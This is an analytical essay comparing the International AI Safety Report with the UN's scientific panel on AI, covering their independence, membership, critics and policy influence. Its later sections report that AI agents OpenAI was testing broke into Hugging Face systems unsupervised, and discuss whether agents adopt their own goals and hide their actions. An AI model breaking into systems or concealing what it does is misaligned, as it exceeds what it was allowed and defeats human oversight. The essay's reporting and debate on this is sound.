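Bengio's team gave governments only an advisory role, which avoided much of the delay and vagueness that Ho and colleagues had feared. The team produced the interim report within six months of the summit. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025 and came out about two months after that cut-off, compared with about six months for the IPCC's 2021 report. Even so, parts of it dated quickly. One headline finding was that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but agents can now do far more.

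The American withdrawal tested this independence. At the IPCC, the United States could have held up the text or had sentences removed if it objected, but here it could only withhold its name. The drawback is that the other 29 governments also have little stake in the findings. None of them approved the text, so they could ignore the report without contradicting themselves.

A geographically representative body would have made the Commission's main decisions. In the Safety Report, one person makes them: the chair, who is also among the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The range of advisers and reviewers and the right to publish a dissent make it less likely that the report simply repeats the chair's opinions. But the next chair could be less scrupulous, and governments would then have little recourse.

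It is hard to tell whether the report has brought experts closer together, which was the purpose of the Commission. In the first full edition, the contributors said they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major". Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, explained in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that much of the disagreement was about timing, with some expecting that humans could lose control of AI fairly soon and others thinking it could be decades away. The 2026 edition says only that contributors "differ on some points". The milder wording may reflect closer agreement or only a change in drafting.

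### Narrower, and less representative

Pouget and colleagues made the most thorough criticism of the interim report, though they also called it the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI. (One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped write the interim report, as had Bommasani, who later praised the full report.) They objected that the report covered only general-purpose AI and so left out systems such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people. It also covered only risks, whereas the Commission was to have covered benefits too.

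Bengio's team at first responded to criticism of this kind by broadening the report. The interim report had promised more on the "AI divide" between countries and on AI's environmental effects, and the 2025 edition had a section on each. But for the 2026 edition, after what Bengio described as extensive consultation, the team narrowed the focus to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It reasoned that scientific understanding is weakest at the frontier, and that others, including the UN Panel, would cover the wider concerns. This is sensible if the UN Panel does cover them, but it leaves the Safety Report further from the Commission's broad remit than it was in 2025.

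Membership has not broadened either. Pouget and colleagues complained that only a few dozen countries were involved, most of them rich, and that Britain had set the procedures alone. The British government later said that the chair and the advisory panel had agreed the procedures. Both accounts could be true if Britain drafted the procedures and the panel accepted them. The membership is harder to defend, because the countries involved are still those invited to one summit in 2023, minus the United States. They include China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so the report is not simply a Western project, but most governments are not represented.

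They also pointed out that the interim report relied on published sources and had no way to take in confidential data or the views of the public. Bengio's call for evidence and the later reviews by companies and civil society groups partly address this, but they do not solve the problem of confidential data. The 2026 edition notes that developers have incentives to keep important information private.

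The best-known objection came from Seoighe, a member of the panel, who noted a concern in the interim report's appendix that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". The report acknowledged that the future of AI was not predetermined, but Seoighe thought the language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then pay less attention. This is a fair worry about any document that lists dangers, though a cheerful tone would also be risky if the dangers turned out to be real.

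In the other note, which was more specific but receives less attention, Seoighe asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people receive, and called the lack of human-rights assessments a significant omission. By January 2025 Seoighe was satisfied, and told Silicon Republic that the team had dealt with the Irish objections about human rights in later drafts. Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had meanwhile joined the report's senior advisers. Seoighe also defended the focus on risk, saying the purpose was to ask what could go wrong. That seems to settle most of the dispute, but the 2026 edition lists human rights among the broader concerns it leaves to others.

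### What governments have done with it

Governments have helped to publicize the report. Ministers from Britain, France, South Korea and India have written forewords for one edition or another, and Australia's industry department has a web page that presents the findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and names the country's panel member. Laws or decisions that a government has publicly based on the report are much harder to find. This may be partly because officials rarely say which document changed their minds, and because the second edition is less than a year old.

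The discussion in New Delhi gives some idea of how far the report is from policy. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that policymakers had to turn scientific findings into workable standards and laws, and that badly aimed rules could give citizens a false sense of protection. She cited, as an example of quick action, a law that makes online services remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them. The report covers this kind of misuse, but Singapore passed the law in 2025, before the second edition came out, and Teo did not credit the report.

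Bengio did not expect the summit to produce treaties. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the report, he placed more hope in informal coordination, and argued that countries would eventually want an agreement out of self-interest, because each would want the others to follow rules. According to Digital Watch, he suggested a more modest improvement at the summit, in which scientists would set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each without choosing between them. The IPCC already does something like this. The Safety Report would have to assess policies as well as risks, and its writers would need to be careful about which options they left out.

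## How close does the UN's scientific panel on AI come to the proposal?

Bengio took on a second, similar job shortly after the New Delhi summit. On 3 March 2026, the 40 members of the UN Panel met for the first time and elected him co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Panel covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, and its members come from every region of the world, so on paper it is closer to the Commission than the Safety Report is.

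### What the General Assembly set up

UN member states adopted the Panel's founding text, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325), by consensus on 26 August 2025. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. At most two members can share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates and sitting members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality.

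Each year the Panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report that synthesizes existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that the same resolution created. The Panel can also produce thematic briefs, short reports on one subject, whenever it thinks they are necessary.

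Almost all of this could have come from the Commission proposal. The clearest difference is that the Panel is not allowed to deal with military AI. Ho and colleagues wanted the Commission to study dual-use capabilities, many of which interest armies as much as criminals. The Panel can assess whether a model would help a terrorist, but not how it would help a state's armed forces.

Governments had less say over the membership than they have at the IPCC. Anyone could apply, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and the General Assembly appointed the whole list. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

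The resolution requires the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and invites governments, companies and foundations to make donations, which must be public. Those resources are scarce. Secretary-General António Guterres began his introduction of the Panel's first report with the UN's cash problems, which he blamed partly on unpaid contributions, according to a United Nations transcript.

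The Panel's future is uncertain too. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the Panel, in the session that opens in September 2027. The members' terms run until February 2029, but they may have published only one full annual report by the time of the review.

### A panel without governments

Unlike the IPCC, the Panel has no assembly of governments to approve its text or set its rules of procedure. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the long argument over this arrangement in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides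 agreed that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies.

An Oxford proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), offered a compromise in which a council of 40 member states would sit beside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. But the negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, and Oweke says they settled for a vague resolution because it was politically expedient. The resolution does not explain how the Panel should make its rules, so the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write the rules and then apply them.

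Oweke negotiated for the side that lost this argument, so has some reason to stress the gap. But the United Kingdom, which was not part of that bloc, asked for much the same thing when the Assembly appointed the members. Its representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed.

An advantage of the panel's distance from governments is that no state can delay a report or delete an awkward sentence. But no state has endorsed the findings either, whereas governments endorse the IPCC's. Pouget and colleagues recommended a fast expert report and a slower intergovernmental one. Instead, there are now two AI assessments in which experts decide the text, and Bengio leads one and co-leads the other.

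### The American objection

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, but it demanded a vote in February 2026, when the General Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

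The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries and China, regretted the vote and said that well-governed AI could improve public services, health and education. Spain's representative argued that no state could build the necessary governance alone. China urged the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, saying the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

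The Panel cannot regulate anything, so the American complaint is wrong if taken literally, but the suspicion behind it has some basis. Supporters want governments to act on the assessments, and the resolution instructs the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance. When Guterres presented the Panel's first findings, he told governments not to wait. A country that opposes international rules on AI has reason to worry about a widely trusted account of why they might be necessary.

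The objection harmed the Panel less than a similar one could harm the IPCC. The Panel's members are individuals, so the two Americans kept their seats.

### The preliminary report

According to Ressa, the members wrote their first report in about six weeks. They released it on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, and called it preliminary because a comprehensive one is due in 2027. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas: the science of AI, its uses in society, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, individual and cultural wellbeing, and governance. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do.

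The members support this partly with test results. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Meanwhile, nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and evidence is growing that they sometimes do not. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share.

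The report gives more space to who controls AI than the 2026 Safety Report does. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The Panel argues that a country can have access to AI and still have no influence over how it develops, and cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

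The most useful findings on benefits concern the conditions for success. AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands from preventable blindness. This was possible because a care network already existed to treat the people AI identified. Ho and colleagues had hoped that a Commission would give roughly this kind of advice on AI and development.

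The passage on jobs is weaker. Employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but some of the gap could arise because the American figure covers only young workers, while the Danish data, as the report presents them, are not limited to that group.

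### How the Panel handles disagreement

The Panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists. The preliminary report documents much more consensus than disagreement, and readers cannot tell which findings divided the members. According to a disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that it was "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, since members who all agreed on a minimum could presumably endorse every point in it.

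Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the Panel had smoothed over its disputes. They asked it to present competing views side by side and to adopt the kind of standard language about confidence that the IPCC already uses. The members do say where evidence is too thin for firm conclusions, as with AI's effects on the wider economy, but this is different from reporting disagreement. Bengio gave a better idea of the disagreement at the launch, when he described some researchers as thinking AI has reached a plateau, which he said no evidence supported, and others as expecting exponential progress to continue. Ministers would benefit from seeing that argument set out, with the evidence each side relies on.

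### The report goes to Geneva

More than 30 members planned to attend the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The resolution provides for a presentation and discussions there, followed by a summary from the Dialogue's co-chairs, but does not require governments to accept or reject the report. The questions Bengio and Ressa took at the General Assembly on 19 June better indicate what governments wanted from the Panel. Bengio recalled that many member states asked about the divide between countries, the concentration of power and their own sovereignty.

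Reporters at the launch challenged the report's lack of recommendations. One asked why the Panel had not called for an international body to examine models before release. Another said the IPCC had spent its early years explaining the science and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that recommendations would politicize the Panel and damage its ability to provide evidence. He said people who had watched governments argue over the IPCC's summary had advised a clean separation between science and policy.

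The answer is reasonable for the Panel, but it leaves the policy half to the Dialogue, which cannot make binding decisions. Some campaigners wanted the Panel itself to take a stand. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the report a "citation collage" and said there was no room for political neutrality about a technology that a handful of billionaires own. McNeil (2026) made a related complaint about the UN as a whole in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. But if the Panel took such a stand, it would confirm the American suspicion and probably lose the support of some governments.

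### A brief within two months

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The brief is about this incident and draws on both companies' disclosures, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

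The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives two possible explanations for the incident. The "default interpretation" is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious possibility is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions. The panel's members gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. They made no recommendations but described practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power that governments might consider.

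Two months is very fast for an international body, and the IPCC took much longer over its special report on 1.5°C. But the brief covers a single event, the Panel issued it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Other people had also done the investigating. The Panel can react quickly when companies and outside evaluators publish enough, but the resolution gives it no power to demand records from a company that withholds them.

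The brief also tested the rule against prescribing policy. The press release quotes Panel member Qinghua Lu as saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's own news service then reported the brief as a call for action, under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (reproduced by Global Issues, 2026). Most people will see only the headline, so they may well think the Panel recommends policies.

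### Who is responsible for what AI does?

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to how the preliminary report defines AI. Salvaggio compares the definition with three earlier ones and argues that the definitions have gradually left out the people who build the systems.

| Definition | Where objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
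| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in autonomy |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| UN Panel, 2026 | No mention | Systems have "varying degrees of autonomy" |

The Panel also writes that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Salvaggio answers that companies trained the chatbots in ways that strengthened this habit and then released them. Countries with little AI expertise may copy the Panel's language into their laws, which could make it harder for them to hold anyone to account.

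Salvaggio is right about the definition, which the Panel could easily fix, but the criticism goes too far as a judgement on the whole report. The Panel's members devote a section to how few companies build frontier models, and say that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Salvaggio approvingly quotes a line in which they attribute harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

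In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a similar attack on the thematic brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They say the agents did what their developers had built them to do, since a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules will take harmful shortcuts. They argue that the Panel turned a familiar failure of security and oversight into a technical mystery about the model. In their view, existing law can already address the problem by making companies liable for the damage.

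The brief partly answers both criticisms. A note explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" do not imply a humanlike mind, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues quote the note but think the rest of the brief ignores it, for instance by comparing the agents' written reasoning to a pattern from human psychology. The brief also discusses liability, and says courts would face hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover.

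The two sides are partly answering different questions. A car maker is responsible for faulty brakes, but engineers still have to find out why they failed. Likewise, an AI company is responsible when its agents do something it did not intend, but someone still has to find out why they did it. The Panel's mandate does not allow it to recommend liability, but it could assess how well liability has worked in other dangerous industries, which would be more useful to governments than a list of the difficulties.

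Tucker and colleagues also ask why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief. It was recent and well documented, which made it an obvious candidate for a rapid report, but Ressa said in July that members had also discussed a brief on children. The July critique had already complained that the Panel had not explained how it ranks subjects, and that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members. The critics did not doubt those members' integrity, but they argued that without a published method, nobody can tell whether a subject comes first because of its importance or because of who sits on the Panel.

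### Company employees and donors

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members hold their main posts at big American technology companies, some of which face accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. The resolution does not exclude company employees, and there is a case for including them, since Ho and colleagues wanted scientists at the cutting edge. The four cannot outvote the other 36 members, and no company can have more than two. But company employees have a larger role in the panel's report, which they help write, than in the Safety Report, where they comment on drafts.

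Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel criticizes developers for testing their own systems but relies heavily on test scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, but the Panel could at least mark company sources, as the interim Safety Report did.

The preliminary report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is private and gets its money from the technology sector. It omits the amounts and conditions of the donations and includes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They are not hostile to the idea of a panel, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it. They want public declarations, as at the European Medicines Agency, and a standing committee that can exclude members from work where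 they have a conflict of interest. They also want the panel to be more firmly separated from its secretariat. The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke says governments had been unwilling to give it that job.

According to the FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, members must disclose all relevant interests, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. These rules address the worry about government influence better than the worry about company influence. The resolution requires disclosure but does not say whether the public may see the disclosures or what should happen when a member has a conflict of interest.

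On 25 September, four days after the brief came out, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Published rules on conflicts of interest would make it much easier to check whether a donor had changed a finding, which a conflict alone does not prove. The Panel could include these rules in its first full annual report, due in time for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.
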